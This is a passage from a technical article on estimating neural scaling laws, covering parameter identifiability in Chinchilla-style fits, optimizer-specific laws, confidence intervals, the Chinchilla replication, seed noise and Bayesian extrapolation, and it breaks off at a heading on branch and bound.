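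The same argument extends to the full Chinchilla law, now in two directions. Its five parameters correspond to one level, plus a slope and a curvature along each of N and D. The curvatures determine the two exponents and hence the sizes of the two terms at the centre of the grid. The floor E is what remains of the level after subtracting both terms, so errors in either curvature also affect E. *Skaling* (2026), which fits several laws to the same kind of data, describes the floor as hard to estimate because other coefficients shift to offset it, leaving wide valleys of nearly identical fits. A better optimizer doesn't remove these valleys. In the same paper, a carefully configured L-BFGS and CMA-ES, a search method that uses no gradients, reached equally good fits.

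### Why the coefficient follows the exponent

The fitted A and α would move together even if the floor F were known exactly. Taking logarithms of the size term gives ln(L − F) = ln A − α·ln N, a straight line with slope −α and intercept ln A. The intercept is the value at ln N = 0, a model with one parameter. The data lie near ln N = 20, so a small change in slope moves the intercept a long way. For example, if α rises by 0.01, A must be multiplied by 1.22 to keep the size term the same at N₀ = 316 million.

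For models spread evenly from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the estimates of ln A and α have a correlation of 0.9994, assuming equal errors in ln(L − F). Widening the range to between 70 million and 16 billion parameters lowers the correlation only to 0.997.

Most of this correlation disappears if the law is written with N/N₀ in place of N, so that the coefficient becomes a, the size term at the centre of the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) divides each variable by its geometric mean over the training runs before fitting, which leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the optimization easier. Centring does not remove the trade-off between a, α and the floor, because that comes from the weak curvature. A very large uncertainty in A is therefore often harmless by itself, but uncertainty in the floor affects every extrapolation.

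### Separate laws for five optimizers

Both effects appear in an experiment on optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice, with the newer Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters in more than 250 runs, at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They first fitted a separate Chinchilla law for each optimizer.

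The table gives their fitted values. The last two columns are calculated from those values for a model near the middle of the range, with 274 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Optimizer | E | α | A | Size term (nats) | Total predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scion | 1.80 | 0.34 | 449 | 0.61 | 2.60 |
| Muon | 1.90 | 0.40 | 1,148 | 0.48 | 2.57 |
| SOAP | 2.00 | 0.44 | 2,175 | 0.42 | 2.58 |
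| Shampoo | 2.00 | 0.46 | 3,580 | 0.47 | 2.63 |
| AdamW | 2.11 | 0.49 | 4,966 | 0.36 | 2.61 |

The coefficient A varies 11-fold and the floor by 0.31 nats, but the predicted losses differ by only about 0.06 nats. The exponent rises with the floor, as expected from the curvature argument. Real differences between the optimizers may contribute to the variation in the fitted values, and rounding the exponents to two decimals makes each size term uncertain by about 10%. Still, the floor is supposed to be the entropy of the text, so it would be strange if it really ranged from 1.80 to 2.11 for models of the same text.

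Volkova and colleagues tested the stability of these fits by refitting with one run left out at a time. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, while α was 0.49 ± 0.03. If A/N^α stays fixed, raising α by 0.03 multiplies A by about 1.8, so the small spread in α accounts for much of the spread in A. The refitted pairs (A, α) and (B, β) lay along curves on which A/N^α and B/D^β were constant. Volkova and colleagues attribute this to the form of the law and the narrow ranges of N and D. Kricheli and colleagues add that the four ratios are too close together to determine the scale coefficients well.

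Leaving out one run changes the data only slightly, so these spreads understate the sampling error. The usual jackknife standard error for m runs is √(m − 1) times the spread.

### Sharing the exponents and the floor

As a remedy, Volkova and colleagues propose a common law for all optimizers:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E.

A fit to the AdamW runs, where both ρ factors equal 1, sets A, B, α, β and E. These values then stay fixed, and each other optimizer gets only its own ρ_N and ρ_D. If ρ_D is 2, each token used with that optimizer is worth two tokens used with AdamW. Since A/(ρ_N·N)^α equals (A·ρ_N^(−α))/N^α, each optimizer effectively has its own scale coefficients but shares the exponents and the floor. The level and slopes of the new runs can determine the two factors without using the curvature.

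On one family of models, ρ_N was between 0.95 and 0.96 for all four newer optimizers, while ρ_D ranged from 1.55 for Shampoo to 2.57 for SOAP. On the other family, ρ_D ranged from 1.16 to 1.75. The gains thus seem to come mainly from better use of data.

The shared law fits the observed runs less closely. The separate fits had training errors of 1.1 to 1.4 × 10^−5, while the reported errors for the newer optimizers under the shared law were about 3 × 10^−4 on one family and 4 to 7 × 10^−5 on the other. But when Volkova and colleagues fitted both versions to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shared law's mean squared error was less than half that of the separate laws for every optimizer. The test covers only one larger size, which is less than twice that of the largest fitted model if the fit included models just below 1 billion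 parameters. The result is still good evidence that the extra free parameters in the separate laws were partly fitting noise.

The remedy doesn't determine the exponents, however. It applies AdamW's fitted values to every other optimizer, so any error in them also affects the efficiency factors. An optimizer that cuts the data term by a fifth has an efficiency factor ρ_D of 1.8 if β is 0.38, AdamW's fitted value, but 2.2 if β is 0.28. Volkova and colleagues interpret these factors only within the fitted range of N and D.

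### What happens with several power laws

A different response to a poor fit is to add terms. Zhao and Ren derive a law with three power-law terms in N from a theoretical model in which a network resolves only part of the structure in its data. With the floor, it has seven parameters:

L = E + A₁·N^(−α₁) + A₂·N^(−α₂) + A₃·N^(−α₃).

A scaling law that adds three power-law terms to a loss floor has seven parameters, namely the floor, the coefficients A₁, A₂ and A₃, and the exponents α₁, α₂ and α₃. The data can determine all seven only if the law's Jacobian has rank seven, meaning that its seven columns are linearly independent. The rank is lower in two situations, however many model sizes one trains. If the three exponents are equal, the columns for the coefficients are identical and those for the exponents are proportional to one another, so with the column for the floor the rank is at most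 three. If A₂ and A₃ are zero, changing α₂ or α₃ has no effect, so the rank is at most five. The extra parameters are therefore unidentifiable when a single power law would have been enough.

Fixing the differences between the exponents in advance leaves five parameters and helps only partly. Suppose that the exponents are α, α + Δ and α + 2Δ, and measure the coefficients at the smallest model, so that u = ln(N/N₁). If one raises the first coefficient by t, lowers the second by 2t and raises the third by t, the loss changes by

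t·e^(−αu)·(1 − e^(−Δu))².

For α = 0.34, Δ = 0.1 and a tenfold range of sizes, setting t to 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.002 nats. The constant and linear parts cancel, so the effect is proportional to the square of Δu. Zhao and Ren show that when the range on a logarithmic scale is narrow compared with 1/Δ, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian J shrinks at least as fast as the square of that range. The condition number κ of JᵀJ depends on the squares of J's singular values, so halving the range raises Zhao and Ren's lower bound on κ by a factor of 16.

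### Removing the floor by differencing

Even the simple law E + A·N^(−α) has a cancellation of this kind, between the column of ones for the floor and the nearly linear columns for A and α. Zhao and Ren address it with a method that Alexander Aitken published in 1927. It uses model sizes with a constant ratio between neighbours and works with the differences between successive losses, in which the floor cancels. If Δu is the logarithm of the size ratio, and d₁ and d₂ are two successive drops in loss, then

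α = −ln(d₂/d₁)/Δu.

The first drop then gives A, and subtracting the size term from any of the losses gives E.

With Hoffmann's values, the loss falls by 0.251 nats between 100 million and 316 million parameters, and by 0.170 nats between 316 million and 1 billion. The ratio of these drops is 0.676, which recovers α = 0.34. If the middle loss is 0.005 nats too high, the formula gives α = 0.30 and the estimated floor falls by 0.07 nats. If it is 0.005 nats too low, the formula gives α = 0.38 and the floor rises by 0.06 nats. Both changes in the floor are more than ten times the original error.

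Zhao and Ren find that when the logarithmic spacing Δu between model sizes is small, the variance of the estimated exponent grows as 1/(Δu)⁴, so halving the spacing multiplies the variance by 16. They suggest at least doubling the model size at each step and using the resulting estimate as a starting point for an ordinary fit to all runs.

Differencing makes the fit numerically easier but adds no information. Neighbouring differences share a run, so their errors are correlated, and a fit that accounts for this correlation uses the same information as one that estimates the floor along with the other parameters. Differencing is useful because it gives a good starting point without a search over thousands of initial values.

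### An overfitting term on a grid that cannot isolate it

Bryant and Liu extend the Chinchilla law in another direction, to training that repeats its data. They distinguish D, the number of unique examples, from T, the total number of examples seen including repeats, and propose

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to every outcome, so its value depends only on the vocabulary size. The factor h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀. The third term of h represents overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks with more unique data. The law has eight free parameters.

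Separating the parameters requires runs in which different terms of the loss dominate. Varying T with a large model and ample data determines b and β. Fitting the overfitting term requires small datasets at several model sizes, or many passes over the same data. Varying only D determines δ and the product c·N^γ, but not c and γ separately. Bryant and Liu consider the floor the hardest parameter to estimate, because it requires runs with large N, D and T at once, which are the most expensive.

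The runs behind the Chinchilla law used each token once, so T = D and the three terms depend on only two independent variables. When Bryant and Liu fitted their law to the 245 reconstructed points from those runs, the overfitting term still accounted for 64% of h at the centre of the grid. With γ = 0.013, it hardly depended on model size and acted as a second power law in the data. The two data terms had exponents β = 1.295 and δ = 0.182.

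Bryant and Liu refitted the law to 200 bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the same size drawn with replacement from the original runs. The 95% interval was 0.11 to 5.11 for β and 0.08 to 5.10 for δ. The floor ranged from 0.42 to 1.88 nats. The near-identical intervals for β and δ suggest that the two terms swap roles from one sample to the next, so these runs do not justify calling the fitted term "overfitting".

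### Interaction between size and data

Under the Chinchilla law, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with about 1,000 models by calculating, at each N, how much the loss falls when D grows by a factor of √2. Taking this difference cancels the floor and any term that depends on N alone, so under the Chinchilla law it would be B·D^(−β)·(1 − 2^(−β/2)) at every model size. The measured difference depended systematically on N as well as D.

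Their law, Farseer, lets the coefficient and the exponent of the data term vary with model size:

L = e^(a₃·N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂·N^β + b₂)·D^(−e^(a₁·N^α + b₁)).

The method fits nine parameters in stages. For each model size, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the differences gives a data coefficient and a data exponent. Smooth functions of N are then fitted to these values. Finally, the method subtracts the fitted data term from each loss, averages the remainder over D at each model size, and fits another function of N to the averages. This remainder combines the loss floor and the size term, which the method cannot measure directly.

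The differences in loss must be measured precisely because they are small. With β = 0.28, increasing D by a factor of √2 reduces the data term by only about 9%, or 0.015 nats for a model like Chinchilla. Li, Zheng and colleagues used about 3 million GPU hours to train an unusually dense grid of models.

They then predicted six runs outside the grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The average relative error was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the Chinchilla law. They call this a 433% reduction, but 433% is how much larger the Chinchilla error is than Farseer's, and the reduction is 81%. The result is strong evidence that, on their data, the interaction is real and matters for extrapolation. On a single ray, however, Kricheli and colleagues report that a fit with such a term is still ill-conditioned and that the term adds another sloppy direction.

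### Better predictions from less identifiable laws

Adding a term to a formula that is too simple reduces its systematic error, but also gives the parameters more ways to compensate for one another. Which effect matters more depends on the runs. Bryant and Liu compared the laws on five published grids by withholding the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute. The table gives the median root-mean-square error in log loss over 200 bootstrap samples, where 0.01 is an error of about 1% in the loss.

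| Source of the runs | Chinchilla law | Farseer | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues (repeated data) | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.060 |
| Gadre and colleagues (high token ratios) | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.063 |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Farseer's advantage is large on its own dense grid and absent on the repeated-data and high-ratio grids. It also needed 200 random starting points for each main fit, compared with 30 for the other laws. Bryant and Liu's law does best throughout, but they designed both the law and the comparison. When they withheld the runs that used the most compute from a small experiment on children's stories, their law had an error of 0.183, compared with 0.167 for the Chinchilla law.

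A good median can also hide bad individual fits. When the runs with the most data were withheld from the Gadre grid, Bryant and Liu's richer law usually predicted better than the Chinchilla law, but its worst fits were worse. Its 95% interval for error was 0.005 to 0.091, compared with 0.013 to 0.060 for the Chinchilla law.

Good predictions also do not validate the parameters. On the Porian grid, Bryant and Liu's law had the lowest error, even though its estimated floor was zero with an interval that reached 2.17 nats. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two laws, Chinchilla and Farseer, to the same 117 runs on computer code. The Chinchilla law gave a floor of 0.219 and a mean relative error of 1.03%. Farseer fitted slightly better, at 0.82%, and implied a floor of zero. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the published formulas predict losses of 0.282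 and 0.279, respectively.

The paper takes the zero floor as a sign that performance on code may have no theoretical ceiling, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points in fit is weak evidence for that. Given the signs of the fitted parameters, Farseer's first term must approach zero as N grows, whether or not any of the 117 runs came close to a floor.

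## Confidence intervals for fitted scaling laws

A fitted loss floor, whether 0.219 or zero, means little without an estimate of its uncertainty. The usual estimate is a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Here, repeating the experiment means training all the models again with new random seeds. Researchers calculate these intervals in several ways, and the results can differ greatly when the fit has a sloppy direction.

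### Linearized intervals

The quickest method is to take the standard errors from the covariance matrix σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹ and extend each interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The estimate of the noise variance σ² is the sum of squared residuals divided by m − p, the number of runs minus the number of parameters.

This works if the fitting error forms a symmetric bowl around the best fit. For a scaling law, the error surface is often a long, curved valley instead. One refit of the Chinchilla law, described below, gave B = 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The symmetric interval runs from about −450 to 4,620, although a negative B would mean that more data makes a model worse. Converting the same standard error to the logarithm of B, and assuming symmetry on that scale instead, gives an interval of roughly 620 to 7,030.

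### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood fixes one parameter at a series of trial values and refits the others at each value. It does not assume that the likelihood is symmetric around the best fit. The 95% interval contains every trial value for which twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit is below 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the noise is normal with known variance σ², twice the drop equals the increase in the sum of squared residuals divided by σ².

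The table gives approximate intervals for F, the floor plus the constant data term, in the earlier example of ten models between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. The intervals are given as distances from F's true value, for the case where the measured losses happen to lie on the curve with Hoffmann's values.

| Noise (nats) | Linearized interval | Profile interval |
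|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.11 to +0.11 | −0.14 to +0.09 |
| 0.01 | −0.22 to +0.22 | −0.40 to +0.15 |
| 0.02 | −0.44 to +0.44 | from F = 0 to +0.23 |

At 0.02 nats, less than 1% of the loss, the runs are also consistent with a nearly straight line in ln N. Any lower floor, down to zero, then fits acceptably, and the linearized interval does not show this. In 2009 Andreas Raue and co-workers proposed using the shape of the profile to diagnose identifiability. A completely flat profile indicates a structural problem. If the profile has a minimum but never crosses the threshold on one side, the problem is practical, and better data could solve it.

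The method's threshold of 3.84 comes from large-sample theory and requires a correct model of the noise. Every refit must also reach its minimum, because a failed refit makes a trial value appear to fit the data worse than it does and can wrongly exclude it from the interval.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap refits the scaling law to thousands of random resamples of the original runs instead of deriving uncertainty from theory. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates gives a standard error, and their percentiles give a confidence interval. The interval can be asymmetric, and the method doesn't require all runs to be equally noisy.

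The bootstrap can only reuse existing runs, so if they all lie on one ray, every resample does too. A given run is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If only three runs provide the information about high token ratios, about 5% of the resamples contain none of them, and the parameters fitted to those resamples can be far from the original estimate. Conversely, an optimizer that stops too early returns nearly the same values for every resample, which makes the interval far too narrow.

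### Replicating the Chinchilla fit

That produced the narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the allocation exponent, β/(α+β). In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI set out to reproduce the fit without access to the original data.

Besiroglu et al. reconstructed the runs from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. The position of each point gave the model size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale has 256 steps, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. They excluded five with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, then fitted the law to the other 240 with the standard objective and starting grid. To estimate standard errors, they refitted the law to 4,000 bootstrap samples.

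The table compares the unrounded published values with the main refit and with an alternative refit that keeps the five outliers. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last row is calculated from the exponents.

| | Published | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
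| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Exponent gap | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.107 |

The main refit gave an allocation exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. The corresponding 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would need 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. (Without rounding the width up from 0.046, the figure is about 510,000.)

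A lead Chinchilla author later traced the problem to averaging the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This made the objective so small that the optimizer met its stopping rule before reaching the minimum, both in the original fit and in every bootstrap refit. The parameters barely moved from their starting values, so the published interval reflected the stopping rule more than the data.

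### Separate intervals and joint uncertainty

Compared with the refit one at a time, three of the five published parameters do not differ significantly. A differs by 0.6 standard errors, B by 1.3 and α by 0.4. E and β do differ significantly, with p-values of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The result for B depends on the scale, because on a logarithmic scale the difference is between two and three standard errors.

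Besiroglu and colleagues also compared all five parameters at once. If μ is the vector of published values, ν the vector of refitted values and Σ the bootstrap covariance matrix, the test statistic is

(μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν).

The test statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom if the published values were the best fit to the full dataset and the reconstructed runs were a random subset of it. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁸, which corresponds to a statistic of at least 235. Adding up the five squared differences, each measured in its own standard errors, would give only about 39. The rest comes from correlations between the parameters.

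An A of 607, one standard error above the estimate, is well within the interval for A, and the estimate of α, 0.348, is within its own interval. But using these two values together raises the predicted loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.09 nats, or about 4%, which would fit the runs very badly. To keep the size term unchanged, α must also rise by 0.011. Over the range of the Chinchilla models, the correlation between ln A and α is about 0.997, so raising both by one standard error is an ordinary sampling error, but raising one and lowering the other by one standard error each is a joint deviation of 26 standard errors.

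Separate confidence intervals for each parameter define a box of parameter values, and most combinations in that box are inconsistent with the data. Sampling the parameters independently from these intervals therefore makes forecasts far too uncertain, while using only the best-fit values ignores the uncertainty. A paper can avoid both problems by publishing the covariance matrix of its fit or the full list of bootstrap refits, so that readers can calculate an interval for any forecast they need.

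The floor and the data term also trade off against each other. The refit raises the floor by 0.124 nats but lowers the data term at 10 billion tokens by 0.123, so the two laws predict almost the same loss there. The refit's predicted loss is 0.017 nats higher for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 0.053 nats higher for Chinchilla itself.

### The effect of rounding

The values in the Chinchilla paper's main text fit the reconstructed runs much worse than optimizer error alone would explain. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments in the paper's source file, including a data exponent of 0.2849 that the paper had rounded to 0.28.

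Rounding β noticeably changes the predicted loss because D, the number of training tokens, is very large. At 100 billion tokens, lowering β by 0.0049 multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, or about 1.13. This adds 0.04 nats, about 1.7% of the total loss for a 1-billion-parameter model, whereas the Huber threshold in the fit corresponds to an error of 0.1%. Rounding α and the floor lowers the predictions by only about 0.01 nats in total.

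The error came from rounding the exponent without adjusting the coefficient. With β = 0.28, a B of about 363 instead of 410.7 would have left the data term at 100 billion tokens unchanged. A paper can avoid this problem by reporting more decimal places or the size of each term at the centre of the data.

To measure the effect of rounding, Besiroglu and colleagues converted the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the residuals, with a scale parameter fitted to the data. The log-likelihood on the 240 runs was 562 for the rounded values, 838 for the unrounded values and 880 for the refit. Rounding accounts for almost nine tenths of the gap between the rounded values and the refit. The remaining difference is 42, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 84, far above the threshold of 11 for significance at the 5% level with five degrees of freedom.

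### An uncertain exponent gap

The refit reduces the exponent gap from 0.054 to 0.018 and makes β the larger exponent. The standard error of the allocation exponent implies a standard error of about 0.026 for β − α, so the 240 runs are compatible with equal exponents. This matters for fits to a single ray, because Kricheli and colleagues prove that in such fits the interval for A widens at least in proportion to 1/ε, relative to the interval for the combined coefficient ψ.

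The gap also depends heavily on the five outliers. Including them raises β by 0.086, about four times its standard error in the main refit. That standard error doesn't reflect this effect because it is calculated for a fixed set of runs. All five outliers had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, a region where the formula seems to fail, so there is a reasonable case for leaving them out. Including them also makes the standard error of B nearly five times as large as B. A bootstrap sample may contain several copies of the outliers or none, and β varies with the number of copies. Near 10 billion tokens, if β changes by one standard error from the fit with outliers, B must change by a factor of about 3.5 to keep the predicted loss the same.

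Besiroglu and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under this change and that the alternative fit favours 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the parameters they list imply an optimum of about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, and an allocation exponent of 0.57 rather than the 0.512 in the paper's table.

### Why the 20-to-1 ratio survives

For the main refit, however, the optimal ratio at Chinchilla's budget is about 18 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used. The published parameters give 59 before rounding and 93 after, and Besiroglu and colleagues quote about 70. The corrected fit therefore agrees with the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper, unlike the published fit.

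Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested this recommendation against another kind of error. They noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ from those implied by the listed network dimensions for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula that counts five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduces 44 of the 50 published counts.

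Refitting the law with the replication's code did not significantly change any of the five parameters, whether the fit used the published, standard or modified counts. The optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, depending on the counts.

They then deliberately distorted the standard parameter counts. Multiplying every N by the same constant changes A but leaves α almost unchanged, so the optimal ratio shifts by a constant factor. Overcounting every model's parameters by 15% lowers the ratio by about 13%, according to the formula for the optimal size. Random errors in N mostly widened the confidence intervals.

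Adding a constant to every count had a larger effect because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. As the constant went from −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays at 0.366, the optimal ratio halves with every tenfold increase in compute when α is 0.20 and grows by 37% when α is 0.48. Subtracting 40 million is unrealistic because it removes nearly all of the smallest model's 42 million parameters. But about 16 million of those are embedding parameters, so leaving embeddings out of N has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a comparison by Pearce and Song in which including embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. Stretching or compressing the range of model sizes on a logarithmic scale also changed α and the trend in the optimal ratio.

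This robustness is compatible with the failed replication. Schaeffer and colleagues started from a properly converged fit, so their result supports the 20-to-1 ratio but not the published parameters, which imply a much higher one. The ratio is also easier to determine than the parameters. The runs at a given compute budget include models that are too small and models that are too large, so their losses show roughly where the minimum lies. DeepMind located it by fitting parabolas, without estimating α or β. Many combinations of the five parameters place the minimum in about the same position.

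The ratio is less certain at larger scales. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit. The robustness tests don't narrow that range, because every refit used the same reconstructed losses and the same formula.

### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds reach different final losses. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) report variation of up to 3.5%, which they round to 4%. They collected losses from 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws and found that the best average error to expect is typically also about 4%. For a model like Chinchilla, 4% is about 0.08 nats, as much as the entire model-size term in its scaling law. Typical variation between seeds must be smaller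 than 4%, because many fitted laws miss the losses they were fitted to by only about 1%.

Standard intervals do include some of this noise. If each run has its own seed, the variation appears in the residuals and therefore in σ². But an interval for the fitted curve describes the average loss over many seeds, and the model that someone eventually trains has only one. Its prediction variance is

σ²·(1 + gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g),

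where g contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the parameters. If the curve has a standard error of 0.5% and individual runs vary by 1%, the 95% interval for the next run is ±2.2%, compared with ±1% for the curve.

This calculation assumes that large models vary as much as small ones. Choshen and colleagues suspect that large models vary more, and found that adding a larger model to a fit sometimes made the forecast worse. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had this effect, and cross-validation on the other models did not identify it as unusual.

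Repeated runs would measure the noise directly. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trains every model five times and averages the predictions before calculating the loss. Averaging reduces the noise, but the resulting law describes an ensemble of five models, which usually has a lower loss than a single model. Choshen and colleagues consider repeated training wasteful and recommend training more models of different sizes instead, because each one then provides information about both scale and noise. However, the scatter around the curve then mixes seed noise with errors in the formula.

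Some published intervals leave out training noise. Kricheli and colleagues compared their designs with 30 random seeds for the optimizer that fits the law, but trained only one model at each combination of N and D, so they state that their intervals cover only the variability of the fitting procedure. Even that variability can be large. Mlodozeniec and Frei, who calculate the full range of forecasts from near-optimal fits, found that a standard search from 3,125 starting points ended with a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum on four published sets of runs.

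### Dependent checkpoints and a wrong formula

Recording the loss at intermediate checkpoints gives many data points from a single training run. Choshen and colleagues found that using these checkpoints greatly improves forecasts. They recommend dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training. Doing so reduced the error for some model families from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

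For confidence intervals, however, checkpoints are a problem. If a run has an unlucky seed, all its later checkpoints are likely to lie above the curve. Suppose 100 checkpoints have errors with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. For estimating their average level, they are worth

100/(1 + 99 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent observations, so a standard error that treats them as independent is too small by a factor of about 9.5. Choshen and colleagues treat each checkpoint as a separate model and do not measure the dependence. A bootstrap that resamples whole runs, keeping the checkpoints of each run together, would account for it. It would not remove another difference, which is that an intermediate checkpoint may be at an earlier stage of its learning-rate schedule than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

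Adding more runs does not correct an error in the formula either. The intervals shrink around the parameter values that make the wrong formula fit best, so a forecast far from the data can have a narrow interval that misses the true value. The five Chinchilla outliers and the interaction between size and data that Li, Zheng and colleagues measured are both warning signs of such an error.

Choshen and colleagues suggest that the standard formula may have too many parameters. Across their model families, three principal components account for 99.49% of the variance in the five fitted parameters. They also found a nearly linear relationship between each exponent and the logarithm of its coefficient. But fits to a limited range of sizes produce that relationship automatically, so it is weak evidence that real networks have fewer degrees of freedom.

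### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over plausible curves, and updates it with the observed losses. The resulting posterior assigns a probability to every combination of parameters, so it captures their correlations. Averaging over it produces a distribution for any forecast. Analysts usually sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the parameter space and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

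MCMC can move very slowly along a narrow, curved valley and miss part of it. More fundamentally, the data barely constrain the fit in a sloppy direction, so the width of the posterior there depends mostly on the prior. Two analysts with different priors for the loss floor can therefore get different forecasts from the same runs, even if both do the calculation correctly.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replace the sampling with a neural network. They generate artificial scaling curves from a prior and train a transformer to predict the rest of each curve from its first part. For each new point, the network outputs probabilities for 1,000 ranges of values. Training raises the probability it assigns to the true value, so with enough capacity and training it approximates the forecast distribution that the prior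 and the observed points imply. After training on 1.6 million artificial examples, it forecasts a new curve in a single pass.

The prior covers more curve shapes than a single power law. Some curves decline smoothly, some have up to three breaks where the slope changes, and some fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Each curve also contains random noise.

Lee and colleagues tested the network on 72 curves for image classification, 44 for language tasks, 192 language-model curves from Choshen and colleagues' collection, and 16 curves that show double descent. They compared it with MCMC fits of five formulas and with an older network for learning curves. One measure was the average log-likelihood, which penalizes forecasts that are inaccurate or overconfident. The table gives the best competing method in each group.

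| Curves | New network | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 3.33 | 3.02 |
| Language tasks | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| Published language models | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| Double descent | 2.57 | 1.32 |

The new network's large advantage on double descent is unsurprising, because its prior includes that shape and most of the competing formulas do not. On the published language models, the new network and the older one are effectively tied, although the new one had the lowest point-forecast error and the paper claims it won on both measures. In another experiment, the researchers started with four observations per curve and used each method's uncertainty to choose the next point to measure. The new network generally outperformed MCMC as observations accumulated.

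The results depended on the choice of prior. Removing breaks and rising segments from the prior lowered the log-likelihood on double descent from 2.57 to 1.20, but raised it on the simpler language curves from 2.77 to 2.92. Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by eye to resemble real curves from several fields, so the results may be worse for unfamiliar kinds of curves.

To check calibration directly, which log-likelihood does not do, the researchers compared each stated confidence level with how often the true value fell within the corresponding interval, then averaged the squared differences. The network scored 0.06 on the published language models, against 0.10 for the best competitor, and 0.08 against 0.15 on double descent. On image classification, one of the MCMC fits had a lower average error than the network, 0.04 against 0.05, but its results varied widely between repetitions. If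 the metric follows the printed definition, an average squared difference of 0.06 means a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between stated and observed frequencies. The network's intervals are better calibrated than most of the alternatives, but its 90% intervals cannot be relied on to contain the true value 90% of the time.

The method also handles only one variable at a time, usually the amount of training data. It gives no joint distribution for α, β and the scale coefficients, so it cannot separate the effects of model size and data or forecast a run at a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

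## Near-optimal fits and forecasts far beyond the largest run

Confidence intervals describe how much a fitted law might change if someone trained all the models again. But a forecast can be uncertain even if the measured losses stay the same, because other parameters may fit those losses equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the forecasts from these alternative fits differ for runs with 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

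### Optimizer error and ambiguity

A single best fit can mislead for two reasons. One is optimizer error, when the search ends in a poor local minimum. More starting points or a better algorithm can fix this. The other is ambiguity, when fits close to the true minimum make different forecasts, and a better optimizer does not help. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this ambiguity the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

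The standard search cannot distinguish between the two because it returns the lowest fitting error (the Huber loss averaged over the runs) among its attempts, but gives no lower bound on the error that other parameters could reach.

Fitting errors are tiny numbers because the Huber loss multiplies most residuals by its threshold of 0.001. A fit that misses every run by 0.5% has a fitting error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. A fitting error 180% higher than that corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.3%.

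### Branch and bound

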